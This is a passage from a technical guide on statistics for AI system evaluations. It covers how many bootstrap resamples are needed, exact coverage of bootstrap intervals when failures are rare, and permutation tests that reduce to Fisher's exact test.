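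When the bootstrap distribution is skewed, one end of a percentile interval has more Monte Carlo error than the other. Hesterberg computes a percentile interval for the mean of 23 telephone repair times, which include one very long repair. With *B* = 10,000 resamples, the interval runs from 10.09 to 25.40, and the Monte Carlo standard errors are 0.066 for the lower end and 0.141 for the upper end. The normal-curve formula gives about 0.11 for both. The upper end varies more because the resampled means have a longer right tail, which makes their density lower there.

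Recommendations for *B* differ widely, partly because they rest on different criteria. Bradley Efron suggested in 1993 that 200 resamples, or even 25, are enough for a standard error and 1,000 for an interval. According to Hesterberg, those numbers were based on the total of sampling error and Monte Carlo error. By that standard, 1,000 is plenty. An interval's endpoint varies by roughly *s* from one evaluation to the next and by only 0.08*s* from one seed to the next, so resampling adds about 0.4% to its overall standard deviation.

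Hesterberg prefers to treat the data as fixed and consider only Monte Carlo error. He wants a 95% probability that between 2.25% and 2.75% of resamples fall below the lower endpoint that unlimited resampling would give, which requires about 15,000 resamples. A comparable requirement for the plus-or-minus interval takes about 5,000. He recommends 10,000 for routine use and more if the result is borderline.

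A small *B* does little harm to coverage, however. Hesterberg compares it to tossing a coin to choose between a 96% and a 94% interval: the average coverage is correct, but the endpoints vary for reasons unrelated to the data. Simulation studies of coverage can therefore use fewer resamples per interval than an evaluator needs when publishing a single interval. The engineering blog of the job site Indeed compared several bootstrap methods for language-model evaluations using 5,000 resamples for each of 2,000 artificial data sets. That is ample for estimating coverage, although any one interval could still change noticeably with a new seed.

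### Andrews and Buchinsky's three steps

Andrews and Buchinsky (2000), in *A Three‐step Method for Choosing the Number of Bootstrap Repetitions*, choose *B* using the data at hand, which general recommendations ignore. Their criterion is the percentage deviation from the ideal result, as for p-values, and they also apply it to standard errors, interval lengths, critical values and bias corrections. The evaluator again sets the largest acceptable deviation, here *d* percent, and the probability of staying within it. Poi (2004), in *From the help desk*, gives the formulas for two of these cases and provides commands for the statistics program Stata.

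For a standard error, the required number is

*B* = 10,000 × *z*² × ω / *d*², with ω = (2 + γ)/4.

Here *z* is the normal quantile for the chosen probability (1.96 for 95%), and γ is the excess kurtosis of the resampled results, which measures how much heavier their tails are than those of a normal curve. Nobody knows γ before resampling, hence the three steps:

1. Set γ to zero and calculate a preliminary *B*.
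2. Draw that many resamples and estimate γ from them.
3. Recalculate *B* with the estimate, and draw the additional resamples if the new number is larger.

Poi's example is a regression on data about 74 cars. A tolerance of 5% with 99% probability gives a preliminary *B* of 1,326, which rises to 1,454 because the resampled coefficients have slightly heavy tails. The article's formula for γ has a misprint. The denominator should contain the square of the variance, not its square root.

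The method also covers the ends of percentile-t intervals. For these, the computer subtracts the original estimate from each resampled one, divides by the standard error calculated from that resample, and uses the quantiles of the resulting ratios. The preliminary ω is then α(1 − α)/(*z*²φ(*z*)²), where φ is the normal density and *z* is the normal quantile for the end. For a 95% interval it is 1.86, compared with 0.5 for a standard error. With 95% probability of staying within the tolerance, the preliminary numbers are approximately:

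| Largest deviation from the ideal result | *B* for a standard error | *B* for an end of a 95% percentile-t interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 190 | 710 |
| 5% | 770 | 2,850 |
| 1% | 19,200 | 71,400 |

Having few failures only modestly increases the number of resamples needed to estimate a standard error. The excess kurtosis of a resampled failure rate is about one divided by the number of failures. For system A, with two failures, meeting the 5% tolerance takes about 960 resamples instead of 770. With only one failure, the requirement would be about 50% higher than 770.

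The percentile-t version does not work here because about 13% of resamples of system A contain no failures. Their standard error is zero, so the ratio has no finite value. The second step is also unsuitable for counts in general. It estimates the density near the interval end from the gap between resampled values ranked a few places above and below it. With counts, these values are often equal, and the formula then wrongly gives a Monte Carlo error of zero for the end.

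### Why BCa intervals need more

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, which Efron published in 1987, refines the percentile interval. As *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) explains, the first step is to find the share of resampled results at or below the original estimate. This share is converted into a normal quantile, the bias constant, which is zero when the share is 50% and there is no bias to correct. A second constant, the acceleration, measures how the standard error changes with the true value and is calculated by leaving out observations one at a time. The two constants determine new quantile levels, perhaps 1% and 96%, which replace the percentile interval's 2.5% and 97.5%.

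Of the two BCa corrections, the bias constant and the acceleration, only the bias constant depends on the resamples, with a standard error of about 1.25/√*B*. When the corrections are small, the constant enters the new quantile level twice, so its error alone moves the interval end by about 2.5*s*/√*B*, nearly as much as the error of an ordinary percentile end. The two errors partly cancel because they come from the same resamples, leaving a combined error of 3.36*s*/√*B*. A BCa end therefore needs about 1.6 times as many resamples as a percentile end for the same precision.

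More resamples are needed if the correction moves a quantile further into the tail. A 1% quantile of a normal curve takes about twice as many resamples as a 2.5% quantile. Indeed warns that the BCa corrections are noisiest for small, skewed data sets, where they matter most. More resamples cannot remove this noise, which is sampling error, because the correction constants come from the same few observations as the estimate.

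### Ends that move one failure at a time

The quantile formula assumes a smooth density, but the difference between two failure counts is discrete. With 500 attempts per system, a resampled difference can only be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, so each end of the interval can move only in steps of 0.2 points.

In the example with 2 and 9 failures, the resampled counts follow two independent binomial distributions, and multiplying their probabilities gives the ideal share of resamples at each difference. The share is 0.76% at −0.2 points or below, 1.86% at zero or below, and 4.06% at 0.2 points or below, so the ideal lower end is 0.2 points, where the cumulative share passes 2.5%. The ideal upper end is 2.8 points, because 2.86% of differences are 2.8 points or more and only 1.50% are 3.0 or more.

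A run with *B* = 1,000 has a lower end of zero or below if at least 25 resampled differences are zero or negative. The expected number is 18.6, and the binomial distribution gives an 8.7% chance of 25 or more. About one seed in eleven or twelve therefore produces an interval that includes zero, although the ideal interval excludes it. The same calculation for other values of *B* gives:

| *B* | Seeds whose interval includes zero | Seeds with an upper end of 2.6 instead of 2.8 |
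|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.7% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 2.4% | 15% |
| 5,000 | 0.08% | 5% |
| 10,000 | about 3 in a million | 1.2% |

The upper end settles more slowly because its share, 2.86%, is closer to 2.5% than 1.86% is. An evaluator can accept this, since no verdict depends on whether the upper end is 2.6 or 2.8. In a percentile interval for system A alone, the lower end is zero for practically every seed, because 13% of resamples contain no failures and the end would move only if that share fell below 2.5%.

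The smooth formula predicts a standard error of 0.056 points for the lower end at *B* = 1,000, which happens to be close to the true value. At *B* = 10,000 its prediction is far too large, because it shrinks only with the square root of *B*, while the chance of a jump falls roughly exponentially. The prediction is too small when an ideal share is almost exactly 2.5%, because the lower end then jumps for about half of all seeds at any practical *B*.

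Percentage criteria can also miss a jump that matters. An interval from 0 to 2.8 is 7.7% longer than one from 0.2 to 2.8, so it would pass a 10% tolerance on length, even though the two give opposite verdicts because only the first includes zero. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (2026) uses a stricter rule for its nested bootstrap, which draws a further set of resamples inside each resample. It uses a pilot run to choose the number of inner resamples so that, in about 90% of simulated data sets, neither confidence limit moves by more than 3% of the interval's width. In the example, 3% of the width is 0.08 points, less than half a step, so the rule would allow no jump.

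The rule for computing quantiles can also affect whether an interval includes zero. Hesterberg's software places the lower end at position 0.025(*B* + 1) in the ranking, which is 25.025 for *B* = 1,000. If the 25th smallest difference is zero and the 26th is 0.2, the program interpolates and returns 0.005. The interval then excludes zero only because of the interpolation. This lowers the share of seeds whose interval includes zero from 8.7% to 5.8%. As Poi notes, choosing *B* so that 0.025(*B* + 1) is a whole number avoids interpolation, and 999 and 9,999 work here as they do for tests.

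BCa intervals also depend on how ties are counted. In the example, 12% of resamples reproduce the observed difference of 1.4 points. If all of them count as "at or below the estimate", the ideal lower end of the BCa interval is 0.4 points. If half of them do, the ideal lower end is 0.2 points, but even with 9,999 resamples about one random seed in twenty gives 0.4.

### Software defaults

Evaluators who don't choose *B* get their software's default. The *bootstrap* function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, draws 9,999 resamples and returns a BCa interval by default. NVIDIA's documentation for its evaluation toolkit, NeMo Evaluator, describes a 95% bootstrap interval from 10,000 resamples. UK AISI's Inspect draws 1,000 by default to estimate a standard error, which is enough for that purpose.

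A resample count that suits one purpose may be too low for another. In the example, an evaluator who sees 1,000 resamples in Inspect and uses that number for a percentile interval has an 8.7% chance of reaching the wrong verdict. Poi admits he has no formal justification for using 1,000 resamples in his interval examples.

### Checking that an interval is stable

No default *B* is large enough for every data set. If system B had failed 8 times instead of 9, the ideal share of differences at zero or below would be 3.3%, and the ideal interval would include zero. At *B* = 1,000, about 5% of seeds would still produce an interval that excludes zero. An evaluator who tried ten seeds would have a 42% chance of finding at least one such interval, which is a good reason to fix the seed and *B* before looking at the result.

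The simplest check is to repeat the analysis with new seeds and see whether the reported endpoints of the interval change, but a few repetitions are weak evidence. In the original example, five runs at *B* = 1,000 all lead to the same verdict about 64% of the time, and twenty runs do so 16% of the time. A more informative check is to pool the runs and compute the share of resamples at or beyond the decision point, which here means a difference of zero or less.

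The standard error of this share has the same formula as that of a p-value. The evaluator compares the share with 2.5% and adds resamples until the gap is several standard errors. In the example, the standard error is 0.43 percentage points at *B* = 1,000, so a share of 1.86% is one and a half standard errors from the cut-off. Reaching three standard errors takes about 4,000 resamples.

Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first wide gap somewhat raises the chance of a mistake. An evaluator who wants a guarantee can treat the share as a p-value and use the sequential methods with a cut-off of 0.025. In the example, the confidence sequence method of Ding, Gandy and Hahn would stop after about 13,700 resamples if the permitted risk of a wrong verdict is 0.001. Davidson and MacKinnon also describe a version of their pretest for two cut-offs, which would suit an evaluator who reports both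 a 95% and a 99% interval and so needs cut-offs of 2.5% and 0.5%.

If the share remains too close to 2.5% after a very large number of resamples, the evaluator can give two values and say that the end of the interval lies on the boundary between them. The share is worth publishing in any case. For example, one paper compares two ways of prompting the model Qwen 3 8B on biology questions and finds a difference of 0.6 percentage points, with an interval from −0.1 to 1.3. A reader cannot tell from the interval alone whether 2.6% or 5% of the resampled differences were at or below zero. For the example with 2 and 9 failures, a report could state that 1.86% of 100,000 resampled differences were at or below zero, with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points.

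For two plain counts from independent attempts, an exact calculation gives the share without resampling. Clustered attempts do need resampling, and a single resampled cluster can add several failures. Possible interval endpoints may therefore be more than one failure apart, and the endpoint may need more resamples to settle.

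## Exact calculations for bootstrap intervals with few failures

When attempts are independent, the observed failure count determines the ideal bootstrap interval, so we can calculate exactly how often the interval contains the true rate. With few failures, coverage is so poor that the choice of *B* doesn't matter much.

### The binomial form of the bootstrap

If a system fails *k* times in N attempts, each draw in a resample is a failure with probability *k*/N, so the number of failures in a resample follows a binomial distribution with N trials and that probability. *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979), which introduced the bootstrap, gives this as the simplest possible example. It lists three ways to find a bootstrap distribution (direct calculation, simulation and series approximation), and yes/no data fall under the first.

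When failures are rare, this binomial distribution is almost identical to a Poisson distribution with mean *k*, so a resample contains *j* failures with probability approximately e^(−*k*) *k*^*j*/*j*!. This formula does not depend on N, so two failures in 500 attempts and two in 50,000 give practically the same distribution of resampled counts. In both cases, about 13.5% of resamples contain no failures.

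The ends of the 95% percentile interval are the smallest counts at which the cumulative probability reaches 2.5% and 97.5%, each divided by N. The table compares this interval with two standard ones. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every rate at which the probability of a count at or below the observed one is at least 2.5%, and so is the probability of a count at or above it. The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation, but calculates the variance at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one.

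| Failures in 500 attempts | Percentile bootstrap (%) | Clopper-Pearson (%) | Wilson (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.74 | 0 to 0.76 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.01 to 1.11 | 0.04 to 1.12 |
| 2 | 0 to 1.0 | 0.05 to 1.44 | 0.11 to 1.45 |
| 3 | 0 to 1.4 | 0.12 to 1.74 | 0.20 to 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 1.6 | 0.22 to 2.04 | 0.31 to 2.04 |
| 5 | 0.2 to 2.0 | 0.33 to 2.32 | 0.43 to 2.32 |

With up to three failures, the bootstrap interval starts at zero. If the data contain *k* failures, a resample contains none with probability of about e^(−*k*), which stays above 2.5% until *k* exceeds 3.69. A system that has failed once cannot have a failure rate of zero, so a lower end of zero is literally wrong, but it rarely misleads anyone.

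The upper ends are a more serious problem because they are too low in every row. The bootstrap finds the counts that a system with the observed rate would produce, whereas a confidence interval should contain the rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. The two approaches give different intervals for rare failures because the spread of the count grows with the rate. With two failures, the bootstrap interval stops at 1.0%. But a system with a true rate of 1.0% produces two or fewer failures in about 12% of evaluations, so the observed count does not rule out somewhat higher rates. The probability falls to 2.5% only at a rate of 1.44%, where the Clopper-Pearson interval ends.

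The table contradicts a claim in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) that the percentile bootstrap "provides robust interval estimates even for accuracy values near 0 or 1". Young tested ten models that screen prompts for harmful requests, and computed percentile intervals from 10,000 resamples. The mistake probably has little effect on the paper's main results, because every model made hundreds of errors, with overall accuracy between 38% and 85% on 1,445 prompts.

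### Zero failures and the rule of three

Efron explains that the bootstrap distribution is exactly right if the true distribution equals the observed one. After zero failures, the bootstrap therefore describes the results of a system that never fails. Such results would not vary, so the interval is a single point at zero.

The usual remedy is an upper limit based on the probability of seeing no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in N independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives an upper limit of 0.6% for 500 attempts and 0.06% for 5,000.

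The limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% error probability assigned to rates above it. The Clopper-Pearson limit in the table is higher, at 0.74%, because a two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% on each side, which replaces the 3 with 3.69. An evaluator should choose between them before seeing the data, because switching to the one-sided limit only when the count is zero makes the error probability larger than stated.

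### How often the interval contains the true rate

Coverage at a given true rate is the total probability of all the failure counts whose intervals contain that rate. For example, if the true rate is 0.1%, testers can expect 0.5 failures in 500 attempts. They see no failures 60.6% of the time, and the interval from 0 to 0 then misses the true rate. With one, two or three failures, the interval starts at zero and contains 0.1%. With four or more it starts at 0.2% or higher and misses. Adding the probabilities of one, two and three failures gives a coverage of 39.2% for an interval that claims 95%. The same sum at three other rates gives:

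| True rate | Expected failures in 500 | Counts whose interval contains the true rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 1 to 3 | 39.2% |
| 0.3% | 1.5 | 1 to 5 | 77.3% |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 1 to 7 | 91.4% |
| 0.7% | 3.5 | 2 to 8 | 85.5% |

Most of the shortfall in the first three rows comes from evaluations with no failures. If μ is the expected number of failures, these evaluations occur with probability e^(−μ). A method that returns only the single point zero in these evaluations misses the true rate every time, so it cannot reach 95% coverage unless μ is at least about 3.

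Coverage falls again between 2.5 and 3.5 expected failures because the intervals can end only at whole counts. The interval for one failure ends at 0.6%. When the true rate passes 0.6%, the intervals from all evaluations with exactly one failure stop containing it, and coverage drops from about 94% to about 80%. Coverage then recovers as the rate rises, because evaluations with zero or one failure become less common. It drops again, from about 95% to 87%, when the true rate passes 1.0%, where the interval for two failures ends. The drops become smaller at higher rates, but just above 1.6%, with eight expected failures, coverage is still only about 89%.

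The interval is also too low more often than it is too high. At a true failure rate of 0.7%, it lies entirely below the true rate in 13.5% of evaluations and entirely above it in 1.0%. A valid 95% interval would miss the true rate in at most 5% of evaluations in total. In safety testing, an interval that is too low is the worse error because it makes the system look more robust than it is.

For a given expected number of failures, the number of attempts hardly affects any of these figures. For example, a system with a true failure rate of 0.01%, tested 5,000 times, also has 0.5 expected failures and an interval with about 39% coverage.

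### Differences between two systems

In the example with 2 and 9 failures, the ideal percentile interval of 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points excludes zero. Robert Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson limits of the two rates, gives 0.05 to 3.01 points and only just excludes zero. The two-sided permutation p-value is 0.064. The result is borderline, so whether it counts as statistically significant can depend on the method.

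A zero count distorts the comparison more. Suppose system A has no failures and system B has six. Every resample of system A then contains zero failures, so all the variation in the difference comes from system B. The bootstrap interval for the difference, 0.4 to 2.2 points, is therefore system B's own interval. It treats system A's rate as known to be zero, although 500 attempts without a failure are compatible with rates up to 0.74%. Newcombe's method accounts for this uncertainty and gives 0.2 to 2.6 points. Both intervals exclude zero, but the bootstrap's lower limit is twice Newcombe's.

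When system A has no failures and system B has four, the bootstrap interval for the difference excludes zero, but Newcombe's interval includes it. The bootstrap interval is 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, and Newcombe's is −0.1 to 2.0. The bootstrap interval excludes zero because only 1.8% of system B's resamples contain no failures.

Such results produce few false alarms in the exact calculation. Suppose two systems have the same true failure rate, with between one and five expected failures each in 500 attempts. The bootstrap interval for the difference excludes zero in 1.4% of evaluations at one expected failure, and this share peaks at about 4.7% near three expected failures. The error rate stays below 5% because a split of none against four is rare among all possible results. It is more common among evaluations with exactly four failures in total. If the systems are equally robust, about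 12% of those evaluations have all four failures on one side.

The percentile bootstrap can have a low false-alarm rate and still have poor coverage, because the two systems' errors tend to offset each other only when the true rates are equal. If system A almost never fails, the interval for the difference is again system B's own interval and has the same coverage. When system B's true failure rate is 0.7%, that interval contains the true difference in only 85.5% of evaluations. The percentile bootstrap is therefore less reliable for estimating the size of a difference than for judging whether one exists.

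### Ratios between two systems

Evaluators often prefer to report the ratio of two systems' failure rates. In the original example, system B's failure rate is 4.5 times system A's. But about 13% of resamples contain no failures for system A, which makes the ratio infinite. The percentile interval leaves out only the top 2.5% of resampled ratios, so it runs from 1.25 to infinity.

An evaluator could discard the resamples with an infinite ratio, and software that skips invalid values may do so without a warning. The upper end then becomes 13. This limit looks informative but has no justification, because the discarded resamples are the ones with the largest ratios.

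Using only the eleven failures gives a better interval. If both systems have the same number of attempts and failures are rare, each failure belongs to system B with probability about *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the true rate ratio. Nine of the eleven failures belong to system B, so the Clopper-Pearson interval for this probability is 48% to 98%. Converting these limits into ratios gives an interval for *r* from 0.93 to 43. This interval includes 1, so the difference is not quite significant, as in the permutation test. The interval is wide, but it accurately reflects how little eleven failures can establish about a ratio.

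When system A has no failures and system B has six, every resampled ratio is infinite or undefined, so the bootstrap gives no interval. The calculation based on the failures still gives a lower limit of 0.025^(1/6), or 54%, for system B's share of them. This corresponds to a lower limit of 1.2 for the ratio of system B's failure rate to system A's. The ratio has no upper limit, because system A's true rate could be arbitrarily close to zero.

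### Why the theory does not guarantee success

These failures may seem surprising, since Bickel and Freedman (1981) showed in *Some Asymptotic Theory for the Bootstrap* that the bootstrap is valid in large samples for many common statistics, though they also gave some counterexamples. For averages, Giné and Zinn (1989) proved in *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* that the bootstrap can work only if the data belong to the "domain of attraction of the normal law", which roughly means that the sum of many observations, suitably centred and scaled, approaches a normal distribution.

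A failure rate is an average of zeros and ones, and it meets this condition for any fixed true rate above zero. As attempts on a system with a true rate of 0.4% increased, the number of failures would grow without bound, its distribution would approach a normal distribution, and the coverage of the bootstrap interval would approach 95%. But 500 attempts produce only two expected failures at this rate, so we can infer little about the actual evaluation from this limit.

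Mammen (1992), in *Bootstrap, wild bootstrap, and asymptotic normality*, let the distribution of the data change as the sample grows, which fits rare failures better. He did this partly because it makes it easier to judge whether a large-sample result applies to a given finite sample. He proved that for an average of independent observations from one distribution, the bootstrap works in large samples if and only if the normal approximation with an estimated variance works. Switching to the bootstrap therefore doesn't help evaluators who distrust the normal approximation because their counts are too small. This equivalence is a large-sample result, so the two methods can still give different intervals in a particular evaluation.

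The proof depends on a condition that both methods need in order to work: the largest contribution of any single observation to the total must become negligible. As the number of attempts grows at a fixed failure rate, each failure makes up a smaller share of the count, but when there are only two failures, each makes up half.

One of Mammen's counterexamples is the case of rare failures. Each of N observations equals 1 with probability 1/N and 0 otherwise, so the expected count is 1 at any N. As N grows, the count approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which is far from normal. The probability that all observations are zero is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%. Every resample from such a sample is also all zeros, so the bootstrap distribution is a single point however large N is, and it cannot converge to the true distribution.

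The problem remains when the sample contains at least one failure. If the count is *k*, the bootstrap distribution is close to a Poisson distribution with mean *k*, whereas the true distribution has mean 1. If two evaluators test the same system and one finds one failure while the other finds three, the variances of their bootstrap distributions differ by a factor of three. Increasing the number of attempts while the failure rate falls correspondingly does not bring the distributions closer together. Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2011) describe a similar problem for data with infinite variance. The most extreme observations dominate the resampled mean, so its distribution remains random even in the limit and is often narrower than the true one.

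*Asymptotics of the Empirical Bootstrap Method Beyond Asymptotic Normality* (Austern and Syrgkanis, 2020) studies statistics that need not have a normal limit, but its conditions exclude a failure count with a fixed expectation μ. The conditions require the influence of any single observation, measured as the cube root of the average cubed change it causes, to shrink faster than N^(−1/3). Each of the N attempts changes the count by 1 with probability μ/N and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so its influence is (μ/N)^(1/3), which shrinks at exactly the rate N^(−1/3).

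Mammen's equivalence holds for averages and similar linear statistics, but Lin and Han (2023), in *On the failure of the bootstrap for Chatterjee's rank correlation*, proved that it does not hold for all statistics. Their counterexample, a measure of association between two variables, has a normal limit, but the bootstrap gives the wrong variance. They also list parameters at the boundary of their possible range among the cases where the bootstrap is known to fail. A failure rate near zero is close to such a boundary.

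The results for fixed and shrinking rates are consistent. Coverage eventually approaches 95% at any fixed rate above zero, but for any given number of attempts, some rates are so low that coverage is close to zero. With 0.1 expected failures, it is below 10%. Convergence at each rate doesn't guarantee good coverage across all rates at once, which requires a stronger property called uniform convergence. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bootstrap asymptotics* makes the same point about the James-Stein estimator and concludes that convergence at each parameter value is an inadequate criterion for saying that the bootstrap works. Because an evaluator doesn't know the true rate, a large number of attempts isn't a reason to trust the interval unless there is also a reasonably large number of failures.

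### Repairs that fail at zero

Modifications of the bootstrap that only rearrange or reweight the observed results cannot help when no failures were observed.

Efron suggested smoothing, which adds random noise to each redrawn value. In a small experiment on the median of 13 observations, he found that it made little difference. In his version, the noise is proportional to the sample's standard deviation, which is zero when there are no failures, so the interval remains a single point. Noise is also an odd choice for yes/no outcomes, because it produces values that are neither yes nor no.

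The BCa interval uses different quantiles of the same resampled results. When ties are split equally, its upper end after one failure in 500 attempts is 1.2% instead of 0.6%, and after three failures the interval runs from 0.2% to 1.6% instead of from 0 to 1.4%. The higher upper ends raise coverage at 3.5 expected failures from 85.5% to 94.4%, which removes most of the dip there. After zero failures, every quantile is zero, so the choice of quantiles makes no difference, and the formula for the acceleration constant is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

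Instead of redrawing attempts, the Bayesian bootstrap gives each one a random positive weight, with all weights adding up to one, and calculates the weighted failure rate. The weights vary continuously, so no attempt drops out completely. With *k* failures in N attempts, the weighted rate follows a beta distribution with parameters *k* and N − *k*, so simulation is again unnecessary. For two failures in 500, the interval is 0.05% to 1.11%. The lower end is almost equal to the Clopper-Pearson lower limit for two failures. The upper end is still too low, because it is close to the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for only one failure. After zero failures, all the weight falls on resisted attempts, so the weighted rate is always zero.

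### Repairs that add information

An evaluator can avoid the collapse by adding invented results, or pseudo-counts, to the data before resampling. Adding one failure and one resisted attempt to 500 attempts without a failure gives a rate of 1/502, and the percentile interval then runs from 0 to 0.6%. Adding half of each instead lowers the upper end to 0.4%, and adding two of each raises it to 1.0%. After zero failures, the pseudo-counts determine the whole interval for a given N, so an evaluator should choose them before testing and report them.

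Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that uses the same idea without resampling. It first assumes that all rates between 0 and 1 are equally plausible. After *k* failures in N attempts, the updated distribution is a beta with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + N − *k*, where the added ones act as pseudo-counts. Its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles give the interval, which is 0.005% to 0.73% after zero failures in 500 attempts. The lower end is above zero even though the system never failed, so the interval misses any true rate below 0.005%. An interval that contains the most plausible values instead of cutting off 2.5% on each side would start at zero.

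The exact coverage of each method, again for a nominal 95% interval and 500 attempts, is:

| Method | 0.5 expected failures | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 39.2% | 77.3% | 91.4% | 85.5% |
| BCa | 37.9% | 75.9% | 90.4% | 94.4% |
| Bayesian bootstrap | 37.9% | 75.9% | 90.4% | 96.1% |
| Percentile bootstrap with one failure and one resisted attempt added | 98.6% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
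| Wilson | 91.0% | 93.5% | 95.8% | 97.4% |
| Beta interval of Bowyer and colleagues | 91.0% | 93.5% | 95.8% | 97.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.6% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 99.0% |

BCa and the Bayesian bootstrap do slightly worse than the plain percentile interval at the three lower rates. Their lower limits are higher for some counts, so they sometimes exclude a true rate that the percentile interval contains. Adding pseudo-counts removes the worst coverage failures. The Wilson and beta intervals have slightly different limits, but they have the same coverage at these four rates because they contain the true rate for the same counts.

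Only the Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage at every rate. It is also wider than necessary at most rates, which is why Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson or the beta interval. For a safety claim about a single system, the guarantee may justify the extra width, particularly since the upper limits for a given count hardly differ. With two failures, all three formulas give an upper limit between 1.43% and 1.45%.

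Pseudo-counts work less well for comparisons. Adding one failure and one resisted attempt to each system changes the failure counts from 2 and 9 to 3 and 10. The share of resampled differences at or below zero rises from 1.86% to about 3.0%, and the interval now includes zero. One invented failure per system is enough to change the conclusion, which is another sign that the evidence is weak. The pseudo-counts also reduce the ratio between the two failure rates from 4.5 to 3.3.

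### Resampling from a chosen rate

Efron notes that resampling need not start from the observed distribution. In a parametric bootstrap, the computer draws artificial results from a formula with an estimated parameter. For yes/no data, drawing from a binomial distribution with the observed rate *k*/N is identical to the ordinary bootstrap, so the interval doesn't change unless the evaluator chooses a different rate. Using (*k* + 1)/(N + 2) gives almost the same interval as adding one failure and one resisted attempt to the data.

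After zero failures, an interval simulated from a cautious upper estimate is hard to interpret. If the evaluator draws counts using the rule-of-three limit of 0.6% as the failure rate, the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are 0 and 7 failures, which gives an interval from 0 to 1.4%. This interval describes the results that a system with a failure rate of 0.6% would produce. It is not a confidence interval for the tested system's failure rate, which has an upper limit of 0.74% at the 95% level.

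A sounder procedure tries many candidate failure rates instead of one. It simulates evaluations at each rate and records how often the failure count is at or below the observed one. The upper limit is the rate at which this happens in 2.5% of simulations. The lower limit is the rate at which 2.5% of simulations produce a count at or above the observed one. Statisticians call this inverting a test. For independent attempts, the procedure reproduces the Clopper-Pearson interval with added Monte Carlo error, so the formula is preferable. When attempts share scenarios and no formula is available, the procedure can simulate evaluations from a model of the clusters. The limits then depend on that model, which is hard to check with few or no failures.

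## Exact calculations for permutation tests with few failures

The ideal permutation p-value has a simple formula because shuffling the labels in the example can change only how many of the eleven failures are assigned to system A.

### Shuffling as Fisher's exact test

Eleven failures can be placed among 1,000 attempts in C(1000, 11) equally likely ways, where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* items from *n*. Of these, C(500, *x*) × C(500, 11 − *x*) give system A exactly *x* failures. Dividing the second number by the first gives the probability of each split, and these probabilities form the hypergeometric distribution. The table lists six of the twelve splits, and the other six have the same probabilities with the two systems swapped.

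| Failures of A and B | Probability | One-sided p-value | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 11 | 0.05% | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.52% | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| 2 and 9 | 2.63% | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 3 and 8 | 8.00% | 0.112 | 0.224 |
| 4 and 7 | 16.13% | 0.273 | 0.547 |
| 5 and 6 | 22.67% | 0.500 | 1 |

The one-sided p-value for 2 and 9 failures is the sum of the first three probabilities, or 0.032. The two-sided p-value is 0.064 because it also counts the outcomes in which system A has nine or more failures.

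This calculation is Fisher's exact test. *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (Ding and Dasgupta, 2015) explains why the permutation test and Fisher's test coincide. Once the number of attempts per system and the total number of failures are fixed, system A's failure count determines all the other counts. The difference in rates, their ratio and any other sensible measure of the gap therefore rank the possible splits of failures in the same order and give the same one-sided p-value. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) credits the equivalence to George Barnard in 1947 and to Ding and Dasgupta.

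An evaluator who has only two simple failure counts to compare therefore has no reason to shuffle the labels. Sondhi and Rice (2017), in *Fast permutation tests and related methods, for association between rare variants*, make this point for genetic studies in which few people carry a given variant and the outcome is whether they have a disease.

Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, found four meanings of "exact" in the literature. Here it means that the false-alarm rate never exceeds the cut-off. With few failures, the rate is usually far below the cut-off.

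### The smallest p-value a given number of failures allows

The smallest possible p-value occurs when all the failures fall on one system. With *K* failures in total and 500 attempts per system, the first failure falls on system A with probability 1/2, the second then does so with probability 499/999, and so on. When *K* is small compared with 500, the product of these probabilities is close to 2^(−*K*). Doubling it for the two-sided test gives a p-value of about 2^(1−*K*).

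This is 0.125 for four failures, 0.062 for five and 0.031 for six. With fewer than six failures in total, a two-sided result can therefore never be significant at the 0.05 level, no matter how many attempts the testers make or shuffles they draw. The next table shows which splits are significant for each total.

| Failures in total | Most even significant split | Its p-value | Next split | Its p-value |
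|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | – | 0 and 5 | 0.062 |
| 6 | 0 and 6 | 0.031 | 1 and 5 | 0.217 |
| 7 | 0 and 7 | 0.015 | 1 and 6 | 0.124 |
| 8 | 0 and 8 | 0.008 | 1 and 7 | 0.069 |
| 9 | 1 and 8 | 0.038 | 2 and 7 | 0.178 |
| 10 | 1 and 9 | 0.021 | 2 and 8 | 0.108 |
| 11 | 1 and 10 | 0.011 | 2 and 9 | 0.064 |
| 12 | 2 and 10 | 0.037 | 3 and 9 | 0.144 |

The limit affects how many attempts to plan for. If system A never fails, system B needs about eight expected failures to produce six or more in 80% of evaluations. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, that takes nearly 8,000 attempts on each system. Sondhi and Rice similarly dropped variants with fewer than five carriers from their analysis because such variants could never have reached the very strict cut-off that genome studies use.

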